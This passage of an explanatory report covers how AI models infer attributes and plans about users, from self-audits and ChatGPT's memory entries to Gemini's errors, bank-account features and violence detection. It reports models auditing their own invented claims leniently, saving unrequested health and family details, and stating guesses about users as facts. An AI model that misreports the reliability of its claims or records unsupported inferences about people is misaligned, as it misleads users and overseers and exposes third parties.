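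A model might also present guesses as fact without any intent to mislead, if its assessment of a claim has little influence on whether it makes the claim. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested this with exam-style questions by raising the penalty for wrong answers. The models' stated confidence stayed about as informative as before, but they failed to use it to decide when to abstain. If the same happens when models write about users, a model could have a usable signal that a detail is invented and still include it. To find out, researchers would have to keep the writing task the same and vary only whether the model must leave out or mark its guesses.

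### Self-audit within and between models

Sun and colleagues also asked whether the models that reported the least over-inference produced the least. The table compares the share of claims each model flagged in its own texts with the share the judge flagged. The last column shows how well each model's self-audit ranked its own texts. It gives the chance that the model flagged a larger share of the claims in a text the judge rated in the worse half of the model's output than in a text from the better half.

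| Model | Flagged by the model | Flagged by the judge | AUC within the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 33.0% | 44.6% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 40.8% | 45.4% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 35.1% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 45.4% | 44.5% | 0.83 |
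| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 49.0% | 37.6% | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 49.6% | 40.2% | 0.77 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% | 0.81 |

Models that flagged less of their own work tended to have more of it flagged by the judge (the rank correlation across models between the first two columns is −0.60). Within each model, however, the judge tended to give worse ratings to the texts with more self-flagged claims.

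Both can be true because models differ in how strictly they label claims. Suppose a lenient model and a strict one each write a description of a home and a gift suggestion, with 20 claims in each text. In the description, the lenient model makes 10 unsupported claims and flags 4 claims, while the strict model makes 8 and flags 12. In the suggestion, the lenient model makes 4 unsupported claims and flags 1 claim, while the strict model makes 3 and flags 6. Each model flags more claims in the text where it makes more unsupported ones. But across both texts, the lenient model flags 5 claims and the strict model flags 18, although the lenient model makes more unsupported claims (14 compared with 11).

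The correlation across models is weak evidence. With only 12 models, its 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, or from −0.87 to +0.14 if the calculation allows for similarities between models from the same company. Sun and colleagues call the result exploratory. The correlation also depends heavily on a few models. It shrinks to −0.33 without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, and becomes +0.29 when the two DeepSeek models are also removed. Because these models were removed after the results were known, the recalculated figures are not evidence of the true correlation.

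The model and the judge also extracted their own lists of claims. GPT-5.5 found about 34 claims in each of its texts, while the judge found 12, so the percentages in the two columns have different denominators. Still, Sun and colleagues advise against choosing a model because it reports few unsupported claims, and that advice doesn't require a negative correlation. Self-reports would be just as useless for choosing a model if the correlation were zero.

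The results within each model are more solid because they rest on 617 to 900 texts per model, but they concern whole texts, so they don't show that a model can pick out the bad claims within a text. Descriptions of homes also generally contain far more invention than gift suggestions, so a model could rank its texts fairly well just by flagging more claims in every description of a home. Comparing texts only within the same task would rule this out.

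Self-audits may also be lenient because the text is the model's own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were more confident in answers that appeared as their own than in answers supplied by a user. Confidence in some wrong answers was close to zero when they came from the user and as high as 60% when they came from the assistant. MirageBench presented each text to the model as "your response", so attributing it to someone else might produce a stricter audit.

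In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, a model's own filter also missed many errors. Participants rated nearly a third of the remaining statements inaccurate.

### The scores in purchase-based profiles

Mitsuhashi and colleagues also tested the scores that their profiling system attaches to its descriptions of buyers. Using the Amazon data, they checked whether customers who had an attribute received higher scores than customers who lacked it. Only three survey attributes directly matched one of the system's tags.

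| Attribute | Customers with it | Customers without it | Cliff's δ | Equivalent AUC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair use | 39 | 489 | 0.334 | 0.67 | 0.0002 |
| Diabetes | 55 | 113 | 0.221 | 0.61 | 0.009 |
| Pregnancy | 34 | 205 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

Cliff's δ is the chance that a random customer with the attribute scores higher than a random customer without it, minus the chance of the reverse. The AUC is (δ + 1)/2. By this measure, the scores were moderately informative for wheelchair use, slightly informative for diabetes and not demonstrably informative for pregnancy. Mitsuhashi and colleagues report that the pregnancy scores clustered near the top of their range.

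Pregnancy was nevertheless the attribute that the same system's profiles predicted best, with an AUC of 0.780. That result came from a model that read a customer's whole profile and could combine many tags, whereas each score is attached to a single tag. If the model gives nearly every pregnancy-related product a high score, the scores can't distinguish an expectant mother from a friend buying a present.

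Mitsuhashi and colleagues do not claim that the scores are calibrated, and suggest that anyone who needs probabilities should calibrate the scores separately. In the pregnancy comparison, only 34 of the 239 customers (14%) reported a pregnancy in 2021. Some of the others may have been pregnant in another year covered by their purchases, but a marketing department that read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance would probably be wrong about most of these customers.

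### Confidence about real people

Few studies have compared a model's confidence in its inferences about real people with whether those inferences were correct, and the most direct test of recent models used only three texts. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short handwritten exam answers about happiness, by a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The models matched each answer to a writer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Random matching would be right a third of the time.

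| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, so it was well calibrated overall. But it was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so its confidence did not help rank its answers by how likely they were to be correct. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, and three of the models tended to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The correlations also include runs with slightly different instructions.

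Lee chose texts that defy expectations (the youngest writer gave the most formal answer), so the test probably exaggerates how overconfident models are about ordinary writing. With only three texts, one misleading text can also produce a negative correlation. Lee presents the work as a case study, not an estimate of how often models misjudge people.

After some of the runs, Lee revealed the true ages and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4's explanations mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 cases, far more than any other model's, although it was the least accurate and most confident model. A model's fluent explanation of its own bias is therefore no sign that its next guess will be better, and this applies to self-audits too.

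Schwager and colleagues had far more data, on a much narrower question. They gave small open models 3 to 72 of a reader's likes and dislikes of comments on a Luxembourgish news site, and had them predict the reader's next reaction. Without special training, the 8-billion-parameter model was right 53.6% of the time, while predicting "like" every time would have been right about 61% of the time. The model's average confidence was about 74%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.20. A 3-billion-parameter version was less accurate (49.1%) but better calibrated (ECE 0.165), so a more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated.

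Training on 57,185 reactions from other readers raised the larger model's accuracy to 75.8% and cut its expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.006. Predicting human behaviour therefore does not inevitably make a model overconfident. But this training requires thousands of cases with known outcomes from a similar group of people. A news site collects such data automatically, whereas nobody has a comparable record of which households were about to separate.

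*I Can Tell Your Secrets* (2025) describes a neural network that infers private attributes from a person's use of the small programs inside a larger phone app. The network's raw confidence was also too high, and the researchers corrected it with a separate set of labelled examples. They were simulating an attacker, who benefits from calibration because it shows which inferences are safe to act on.

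*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports a more favourable result. In tests on synthetic comments from invented users, the system's ratings of certainty and difficulty agreed well with human judgments. However, the comments were designed to contain clues to the attributes, and a real person's records may contain none.

There is little direct evidence about households and their plans. The closest work is *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026), which tests 13 models on 32 tasks from six American household surveys. Some tasks ask for probabilities, including the chance that a household will move within a year. The benchmark scores a model by how closely its probabilities match the household's own estimates, so it doesn't measure calibration against later events. The models also receive the household's earlier survey answers, which are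 much more direct evidence than a list of purchases.

Even so, no model predicted these probabilities better than repeating the household's previous answer. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models underestimating how persistent beliefs are. In the four tasks without a policy change, 26.9% of the answers were identical to the household's last one. Models also did poorly with conversations. In *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024) asked eight older models to estimate how sure the people in a dialogue were about its outcome, and the models explained at most 7% of the variation.

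## What deployed assistants store and assume about their users

EU law lets people demand a copy of the data that a company holds about them, and the copy that OpenAI gives ChatGPT users shows what the assistant saved to its memory and when. These copies provide evidence of what a commercial assistant records about real people in ordinary use, which companies don't publish and researchers can't learn from tests with invented users.

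### What ChatGPT saved

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the data of 80 people, most of them in Europe or the United States, who had requested these copies and donated them. All had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and held at least 100 conversations with it. The researchers found 2,050 memory entries, each a short statement such as "User likes Nirvana." The entries belonged to 65 of the 80 people, an average of about 32 each. Even in the conversations where ChatGPT saved something, only about one user message in eleven led to an entry.

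To find out whether users had asked for the entries, Dash and colleagues searched the messages that triggered them for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". They found such a request for only 84 entries (4%), so ChatGPT apparently wrote the other 96% without being asked. The search would have missed requests worded differently, such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian". The paper also lists only English search words, although 30 of the 65 people mainly used other languages.

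Still, requests seem to be rare. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella used GPT-5 to label 12,112 entries from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan, and found signs of a request in just 0.6% of the entries. Garimella, who also worked on the study of ChatGPT histories from four countries, calls this a first pass that may contain errors.

### Sorting the entries

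Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the entries by EU law's definitions of personal data and special category data (the most strictly protected kinds, such as data about health and religion). GPT-4o found personal data in 28% of the entries and special category data in 7%. The 28% is best read as the share of entries with identifying details such as a name or occupation, because legally almost anything saved about an identifiable user is personal data. Health was the most common special category, and 35% of the people had at least one entry about it. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save such details unprompted.

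Both percentages are rough. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but they agreed with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. If those 100 entries were typical, answering "no" to every question would have matched GPT-4o's answers about 82% of the time on average (72% on personal data and 93% on special category data), more often than the researchers did.

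GPT-4o also labelled the entries for psychological content, using seven categories from research on how people understand one another's minds. An entry could fall into several categories, and 52% fell into at least one. Of these, 73% recorded a desire, 16% an intention, 14% an emotion and 11% a belief. Knowledge, perceptions and non-literal language were less common. The researchers agreed with each other 96% of the time and with GPT-4o 93% of the time. Most entries lack most of the categories, so answering "no" every time would have scored roughly 90%, which makes these agreement rates less impressive than they sound.

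The label "psychological" also makes most of these entries sound more intimate than they are. A preference counts as a desire, so even a taste in music is classed as psychological. In Garimella's larger collection, about 65% of the entries contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. But Dash and colleagues quote some intimate entries, including one about a user who feels lonely despite having friends and family and another about a user's fear of failure in career decisions.

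Intentions appear in 16% of the psychological entries, which is about 8% of all entries, or roughly 170. This is a rough count of people's plans. It includes "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation", which is not a definite plan, and it could miss an entry about preparing for a job interview if that entry were in another category. The entries also mostly record what people had told ChatGPT, so they are not evidence that it can predict a plan nobody has mentioned.

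Garimella found family details, such as marital status, children or parents, in 3.7% of entries, and information identifying people other than the user in 5.8%. More than a quarter of users had at least one entry that identified someone else. Some of the 23 entries containing medical records described fertility treatments. ChatGPT had saved these details as facts for later use, and a partner or child would have no way of knowing about them.

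### How much came from the users

Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of an entry's words also appeared somewhere in the user's history. The share was 47% when they compared entries only with the message that triggered them, and 63% when they included the user's earlier messages in the same conversation. They conclude that 84% of the entries are "directly grounded" in what users said, but their figure measures average word overlap and doesn't show how many entries are grounded.

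Word overlap is a weak test of whether the history supports an entry. An entry that someone dislikes Nirvana would match the history about as well as an entry that they like it. The full history also included ChatGPT's own earlier entries, so a new entry could match an old one that was wrong. The remaining 16% is the average share of words without a match, not the share of entries that were invented.

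GPT-4o's ratings of how well the user's history supported each entry are a better measure. The researchers checked 50 entries and agreed with the ratings 93.7% of the time. The table shows the share of entries with each rating and examples from the paper. For some examples, GPT-4o was given only the triggering message.

| Rating | Share of entries | What the user wrote | What ChatGPT saved |
|---|---|---|---|
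| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | Asked for help with questions for a job interview | The user is preparing for the interview |
| Logically inferred | 14% | Asked for cheap meals that give more energy | The user wants more energy through diet |
| Weakly supported | 5% | "Give me bands like Nirvana" | "User likes Nirvana." |
| Unsupported | 4% | Asked for a cover letter and attached a file | The user's name |

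By this measure, 9% of the entries, or about 185, went beyond the evidence. The true figure may be lower, because GPT-4o had no access to the files users uploaded. For example, ChatGPT probably got the name in the last row from the attached file, in which case the entry was supported.

The Nirvana entry is a reasonable guess, since most people who ask for similar bands presumably like the original. But the user could have been choosing music for a friend's party. ChatGPT saved the conclusion without the request behind it and worded it as flatly as a diagnosis that a user had typed out. When a model uses the entry months later, the wording doesn't show that it was a guess rather than something the user said.

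Another weakly supported entry came from a request to give someone a more interesting occupation than travel writer. ChatGPT saved that this person was now the creative director of a sustainable fashion brand, a job it had apparently invented, probably for a fictional character.

GPT-4o checked the entries against the conversations, but nobody asked the 65 people whether the entries were true. If a user asks about arthritis on her mother's behalf but writes "I", the conversation would strongly support a false entry that the user has arthritis.

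### Saving facts and filling gaps

In MirageBench, which uses invented people, only 26% of claims restated what the person had said, compared with 77% of ChatGPT's memory entries. The figures rise to 58% and 91% if we also count claims that follow from the person's words in one common-sense step.

The two results are compatible because the tasks are so different. Most of the writing in MirageBench required some invention, whereas ChatGPT only has to shorten the user's own words when it saves a memory. It can also save nothing, as it did after most messages. The amount of evidence also differed, since GPT-4o could look for support anywhere in a person's history, not just in three facts.

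What an assistant stores also depends on what its designers ask for. In a memory pilot, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for personality traits and predictions as well as facts. It stored about four times as many inferred attributes in eight messages as the number of entries ChatGPT saved per person over months of real use.

An assistant whose memory is mostly faithful to what a user said can still infer too much from it later. If a user asks ChatGPT what sort of flat would suit her, it may answer from a handful of saved facts, which puts it in much the same position as the models in MirageBench.

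### From separate entries to a running summary

The list that Dash and colleagues studied is no longer the main form of ChatGPT's memory, according to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*. OpenAI introduced the list of saved memories in April 2024. A year later, it added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that compiles memories from past conversations. Dash and colleagues counted only saved entries, so they may have missed things that this process had already inferred about the same people. In June 2026, OpenAI began moving users to a stronger version, which keeps an up-to-date summary of the user that they can read and correct.

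According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use, and the list of sources that sometimes appears under a reply may also be incomplete. Memory can now draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as well as past chats. Researchers repeating the study would therefore struggle to collect everything ChatGPT had stored, and the 9% may not hold for the new system.

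OpenAI uses a trip as an example of how ChatGPT updates its memories. ChatGPT might store that a user is going to Singapore in July and, once the trip ends, revise this to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The revision improves the record if the user went. But if ChatGPT makes it only because July has passed, with no evidence that the user travelled, it will replace an outdated memory with a false one for anyone who cancelled.

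OpenAI tested whether the new system recalls useful facts, follows users' preferences and takes account of passing time, and reports gains on all three. None of these tests would measure how often a summary includes things the user never said.

### Google's account of Gemini's errors

Google has been more open about what its assistant gets wrong. In January 2026 it launched Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini consult a user's Gmail, photos, YouTube activity and searches. Venkatachary lists the feature's known errors with examples, but explains little about their causes. A person's emails and photos often exceed what the model can read at once by orders of magnitude, so the system searches for pieces that seem relevant to a request and gives the model only those.

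This probably explains many of Gemini's mistakes about transactions. Gemini often assumes that a confirmation email means the user kept the item or attended the event. In Google's example, it recommends the next book in a series although the user returned the first one the day after buying it. The order and the return are in separate emails, and a search for the user's reading tastes can easily find the order and miss the return. Even a thorough search will miss the return if the user took the book back to a shop and received no email.

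Gifts cause a different problem, because the model can be wrong even when no email is missing. When someone buys heavy metal tickets for his brother, the receipt correctly shows who paid, but Gemini wrongly treats the payer as the fan. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives a similar example of a man who doesn't love golf but has hundreds of photos taken at a golf course because his son plays. More photos wouldn't correct this mistake, and might make the model more confident in it, because a father who goes along every weekend collects as many as a keen golfer does.

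Gemini also confuses family roles, mistaking a mother for a grandmother or a sibling for a friend. Google attributes this to ambiguous text in emails. Relatives seldom spell out how they are related, and the words they use depend on who is speaking to whom. If a woman's mother signs her messages "Grandma" for the sake of the children, the emails suggest that she is the woman's grandmother. Siblings mostly call each other by their first names, as friends do.

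The most painful error on the list is to miss a divorce or a death. Gemini might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner whom the user has left. Years of bookings and photos show the couple together, while the separation may leave only a gap, or a few emails that a search for restaurants wouldn't find. The language model that read Amazon purchase histories detected divorces no better than chance. Because few households go through a divorce in any one year, an assistant could assume that every marriage continues and be right about nearly all of its users while missing every divorce.

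Users can correct Gemini, but it sometimes overlooks the correction. Someone who tells it "I don't usually eat steak" may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. The correction helps only if the system finds it among thousands of records when the user next asks about dinner, and the receipts that suggested steak are still in the inbox. Google says such errors are more common with ambiguous prompts, and the word "usually" makes this one ambiguous.

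Gemini may also fill an Australian itinerary with coffee shops because the user likes coffee, which resembles the irrelevant use of memory that Hu and colleagues measured. It may treat an upcoming deadline for a graduate programme as already past.

Google does not say how often these errors occur. Woodward says the company tested the feature extensively but had not eliminated mistakes. The list of errors describes the feature at launch, when it ran on Gemini 3.

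### Access to receipts and bank accounts

Assistants can now read the kinds of records that researchers previously had to obtain from volunteers or banks. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) is the main source on ChatGPT's access to bank accounts. The details on Claude come from press reports of Anthropic's November 2026 launch, Keverenge's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026).

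| Feature | Records | Starting setting | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Personal Intelligence | Gmail, including receipts; photos; YouTube and search activity | Off until the user connects apps | Paying US subscribers at launch |
| ChatGPT, Memory | Past chats, files, connected apps such as Gmail | User connects apps; OpenAI's help page gives no general default for Memory | Varies by plan and region |
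| ChatGPT, Finances | Balances, transactions, investments, debts | User links accounts | US Plus and Pro subscribers |
| Claude, Personal Finance | Up to two years of bank and card transactions, but not investment holdings | User links accounts | US Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers |

Both finance features connect through Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts, and neither assistant can move money. Keverenge also reports that Gemini can analyse spending through Google Wallet. None of these announcements describes a direct link to a retailer's order history, but order confirmations in a user's inbox can provide much of the same information.

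In a footnote, Woodward mentions one exception to Google's "off by default" setting. People who had connected apps to Gemini before January 2026 kept those connections, with limited functions such as looking up information, until they chose the new feature.

The companies also differ in what they do with the material afterwards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026) reports that Anthropic promises no advertising and no training on financial conversations. OpenAI trains on these conversations if the user's general setting allows it. When a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT wrote about the data stays in the chat history until the user deletes it. Google trains Gemini on prompts and replies and, according to Venkatachary, on the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" used to produce the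 replies, but not directly on people's inboxes.

An assistant with access to real transactions can still draw conclusions that don't follow from them. In an OpenAI demonstration, ChatGPT reviews a user's spending from 1 February to 9 May and proposes monthly limits that it estimates could save about $705 a month. The user spent about $1,620 on dining in that time, or roughly $500 a month, so the proposed limit of $450 would save about $50 a month, not the $200 that ChatGPT estimates. At the user's actual rate of spending, all the proposals together would save between $240 and $350 a month. OpenAI reports that the default model scored 79 out of 100 on a test of financial tasks that the company developed with experts, but that score doesn't measure how often such errors occur.

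In NYU's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts*, Rosanna Bellini, an assistant professor there, warns that linking a joint or custodial account can expose a spouse's or child's finances without their consent. It can also lead to errors about the user. If a husband links the couple's account, ChatGPT may attribute his wife's payments to a clinic or a solicitor to him.

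## Inferring plans, from pregnancy to suspected crime

An assistant that can read a couple's bank payments may see that one of them has paid a solicitor and guess that this person plans to leave the marriage. Plans are harder to infer than attributes, even for a model that reads the records perfectly.

### Undecided people and missing facts

A woman who reads about fertility clinics may still be undecided, so a claim that she is planning a pregnancy may be neither true nor false yet. A probability helps only if the model's output specifies what it refers to. It could be the chance that she would say yes if asked today whether she is planning a pregnancy, or the chance that she will start trying within a year, and these could differ widely.

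Checking inferred plans against what happened later would give a poor score even to a model that inferred every plan correctly. Suppose that 20 of 100 households intend to move this year and 12 of them do, while 4 of the other 80 have to move unexpectedly. A model that correctly identified all 20 intentions would seem to be wrong about 8 of them and to have missed 4 of the 16 moves.

Revealing a prediction about someone's plans, or acting on it, can also change what happens, whereas inferring that someone has diabetes doesn't change whether they have it. An employer who suspects that an engineer is about to resign may offer her a raise, so she stays and the prediction looks wrong. Or the employer may pass her over for promotion, and she leaves because of it, which makes a baseless guess look right.

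### What Target knew about its customers

*How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012), Charles Duhigg's article in The New York Times Magazine, made Target's pregnancy predictions famous. Andrew Pole, a statistician at Target, used its baby registry, where expectant mothers had given their due dates, to study how their purchases changed during pregnancy. According to Duhigg, Pole found about 25 products, including unscented lotion and mineral supplements, that he could use together to give each shopper a pregnancy score and a rough due date.

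Strictly speaking, a pregnancy is an attribute, because it already exists. Target wanted to know about it to influence where the parents would shop for the next few years, which was still undecided.

The existence of Target's model is well documented. Pole described the work to Duhigg and had spoken about it at an industry conference in 2010. The famous anecdote in the article is much less certain. In it, a man walks into a Target near Minneapolis and complains that his daughter, who is still at school, has received coupons for baby clothes and cribs. The manager apologises, and when he phones a few days later to apologise again, the father says he has learned that his daughter is due in August.

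Duhigg attributes the story to an employee who took part in the conversation, but he doesn't name the employee or the family. Target told him his account contained inaccuracies and declined to go through them. Even if the conversation took place, it doesn't show that the model had picked out the daughter, since Target could have sent the same coupons to many homes for other reasons.

One correct guess is also weak evidence of accuracy. As Tim Harford pointed out in *Big data: are we making a big mistake?* (Financial Times, 2014), the public never hears about the women who received such coupons and were not pregnant. Target has not published an error rate. On reasonable assumptions, the language model that ranked Amazon customers fairly well for pregnancy would still have been wrong about most of the households it flagged.

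Duhigg also reports that some women reacted badly to the coupons, so Target began placing offers for nappies next to offers for lawnmowers and wine glasses to make the selection look random. This made Target's guesses harder for customers to notice but did not make the guesses more accurate.

### Plans in phones and chats

PRIVA-SEE, the system that drew inferences from volunteers' phones, also produced statements about reproductive health, typically about plans to become pregnant or avoid pregnancy. These made up about six (0.26%) of the roughly 2,300 statements that participants saw, too few to estimate how often such statements are right. One example in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* describes a woman who has had problems with birth control and "is seeking alternative methods". Another mentions an interest in prenatal care or parenting resources, which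 "may indicate" that the user is preparing for a new child.

The second statement is properly hedged, but it could describe someone who wants a child, someone who is already pregnant or someone with a pregnant sister. The evidence can be just as ambiguous. In one explanation, the model cited a calendar entry with only a name and the word "Ultrasound" as a possible sign of pregnancy. Doctors also use ultrasound to look for gallstones and thyroid lumps, and people put relatives' appointments in their calendars.

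Chat histories give a model more information from which to draw inferences. In July 2026 Brian X. Chen, a technology columnist for The New York Times, asked ChatGPT and Gemini what they had inferred about him that he had never told them. The Star in Malaysia also ran his column, as *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you* (2026). According to *ChatGPT και Gemini* (Νιάκα, 2026), the chatbots estimated his age range, income and area of residence, and Gemini gave more detail because he had used it more. One of his prompts asked them to predict, among other things, the next decision he was likely to make in his life.

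Forward Future's newsletter item *Your chatbot has a file on you* appears to summarise the same test. It reports that one chatbot identified the user as a frugal shopper who did a lot of research before buying, and predicted that he was about to downsize something big. A few days earlier, he had suggested to his wife that he might sell his car.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The prediction would have fitted a house, a motorcycle or a job just as well. The user had only raised the idea of a sale, so the prediction matched something he was considering. The chatbot may also have had a direct clue, because Νιάκα lists a question about repairing a car among the ordinary queries behind the profiles. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found in 2024 that ChatGPT could produce "a convincing pseudo-horoscope" about him from only a few stored notes.

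Successful predictions also make better stories than failed ones. If ten people each ask for one prediction, and each prediction has a one in ten chance of fitting by luck, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will have a success to report. In a proper test, many users would save their predictions, each with a deadline and a stated confidence, and researchers would count the failures as well as the successes.

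Sometimes a model doesn't have to predict a user's plan, because the user has already revealed it. University at Buffalo's *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (2026) describes a collection of nearly 250,000 real chatbot queries, containing more than 150,000 phrases marked as disclosing something private, such as plans, preferences or details of work. People often don't realise they have disclosed these things. If a user mentions a holiday when asking for packing advice, an assistant that brings it up later may seem to have predicted it.

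### Aims behind an agent's requests

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using other software, leaves traces of the user's aims with every service it contacts. Many agents reach these services through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The operator of a service sees which tool the agent called, what inputs it supplied and what the tool returned, but not the user's words. In *IntentMiner*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well a curious operator could reconstruct the user's request from these traces.

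For each tool call, their program has a language model guess the purpose from the tool's name and description, refine the guess using the inputs, and check it against the result. The model then combines its guesses for all the calls into one statement of what the user wants. The test used ToolACE, a set of 11,300 machine-written dialogues, of which 1,043 involve requests for tools. Three other models judged whether each reconstructed aim matched the original request.

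On average, 73% to 86% of the aims matched, depending on which of six models did the reconstruction. The abstract reports over 85%, but only Gemini 2.5 reached that level. Leaving out any one of the three steps lowered the match rate by 14% to 22%. Without the inputs, for example, the program inferred that a user wanted to know the languages of some country, but not that the country was Brazil.

Much of this is closer to reading than to inference. In one example, a user asks for a diet suited to high blood pressure, borderline high cholesterol and prediabetes. The agent passes all three conditions to the tool, and the reconstructed aim lists them. The program does less well with an actual plan, when another user mentions planning to invest in a bank and asks for its financial ratios and credit risk. From the tool calls, the program concludes that the user is considering "potential investment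 or lending decisions". This is sensible but leaves open whether the user is an investor or a lender.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that few of the dialogues are about sensitive matters. Only 204 contain the word "health", and some of those concern the health of the environment. The experiment is good evidence that an outside service can usually tell what an agent has been asked to do, but it doesn't test whether the service could work out what the user intends to do with the answer.

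The most a shopper would pay for something is closer to an unstated plan, since shoppers rarely announce it and may not have decided. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had one AI agent buy wireless headphones from another in conversations of up to four turns each. A separate model instance then read the transcript and estimated the buyer's maximum price. All three roles used Claude Haiku 4.5.

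In half of the 720 conversations, the buying agent received a description of its customer, such as a graduate student on a very tight budget or an audiophile who has spent thousands on equipment, but not a maximum price. Alavi and Nozari had assigned each of the six descriptions a maximum price between $50 and $500. In the other conversations, the agent received one of these prices as its budget instead of a description, and was told to keep it secret.

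With a description, the estimates rose by $1.00 for every dollar of the assigned price (95% interval $0.96 to $1.05), and the average error was $48. With a secret budget, they rose by only 21 cents per dollar, and the average error was $92, not much better than the $117 that would have come from guessing $150 for every buyer. The agents hid the number fairly well, but the description influenced everything they asked about. When the researchers removed occupations, possessions and other personal details from the transcripts, the estimates still rose by 93 cents per dollar. For example, a buyer who worries whether a $40 upgrade is worth it reveals something about their budget without mentioning their job.

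But the study involved no real customers, and the "true" prices were the researchers' idea of what such people would pay. A real graduate student might spend $300 on headphones and save on everything else. The same model also wrote the conversation from the description and estimated the price from the conversation, so both steps relied on the same assumptions about students and audiophiles. Alavi and Nozari argue that the effect should appear in any model trained on dialogue, but they tested only one. Their study makes it plausible that an agent reveals a customer's description through its behaviour, but it can't show how closely a seller could estimate the most a real person would pay.

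Errors in these estimates could also lose a seller sales. The graduate student was assigned a maximum of $50, but the average estimate was $88. If the student would pay no more than $50, a seller who charged $88 would lose the sale and might wrongly conclude that the student had never intended to buy.

### One user in 100,000

A wrong guess about a planned attack can do far more harm than one about a headphone purchase, which loses someone a discount or a sale. People can die if a company ignores a real threat, and a false alarm can bring armed police to the home of someone who was writing a novel. Plans for attacks are also so rare that even a very good detector is unreliable.

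Suppose 1 user in 100,000 is planning violence, and a detector flags 99% of these users and 1% of everyone else. Among ten million users, the results would be as follows.

| Users | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning violence | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Not planning violence | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| All | 100,098 | 9,899,902 | 10,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 100,098 flags are right, or about 1 in 1,000. Catching every planner would add just one correct flag. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would help far more, leaving about 1,000 false flags, but still only 9% of the flags would be right.

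These numbers are optimistic. To measure a 99% detection rate, a company would need many conversations by people known to have been planning violence, and few such people exist. It would also have to decide what counts as a plan, since a teenager who writes that he wants to kill his brother may only be briefly angry.

Human review can make the remaining flags much more likely to be right. Suppose that reviewers read all the flagged conversations, clear 99% of the harmless users and keep the flags on 90% of the dangerous ones. About 89 correct flags and 1,000 false ones would remain, so about 8% would be right. The reviewers would also have wrongly cleared ten people who were planning violence. At five minutes per user, the work would take more than 8,000 hours, and strangers would read the private conversations of 100,000 people, nearly all of them innocent.

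An 8% chance that someone is preparing to kill may well justify looking further, but not treating that person as guilty. Evidence of a different kind helps most, such as a recent gun purchase or a threat that a classmate heard. If such evidence were 100 times as common among the dangerous users as among the rest, finding it would raise the probability from 8% to about 90%. A second reading of the same chat adds much less, because an untitled piece of fiction is likely to mislead both readers.

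Intervention makes the system's accuracy harder to measure. If the police visit a man who then abandons his plan, the company sees a referral with no attack, which looks exactly like a false alarm.

### When companies contact the police

OpenAI described its procedure in August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*. When users seem to be planning to harm others, automated systems send their conversations to a small team, which can ban their accounts. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI may refer the case to the police. At that time it did not refer cases of self-harm, because of how private the conversations are. American law allows companies to disclose messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but it doesn't require them to look for such dangers.

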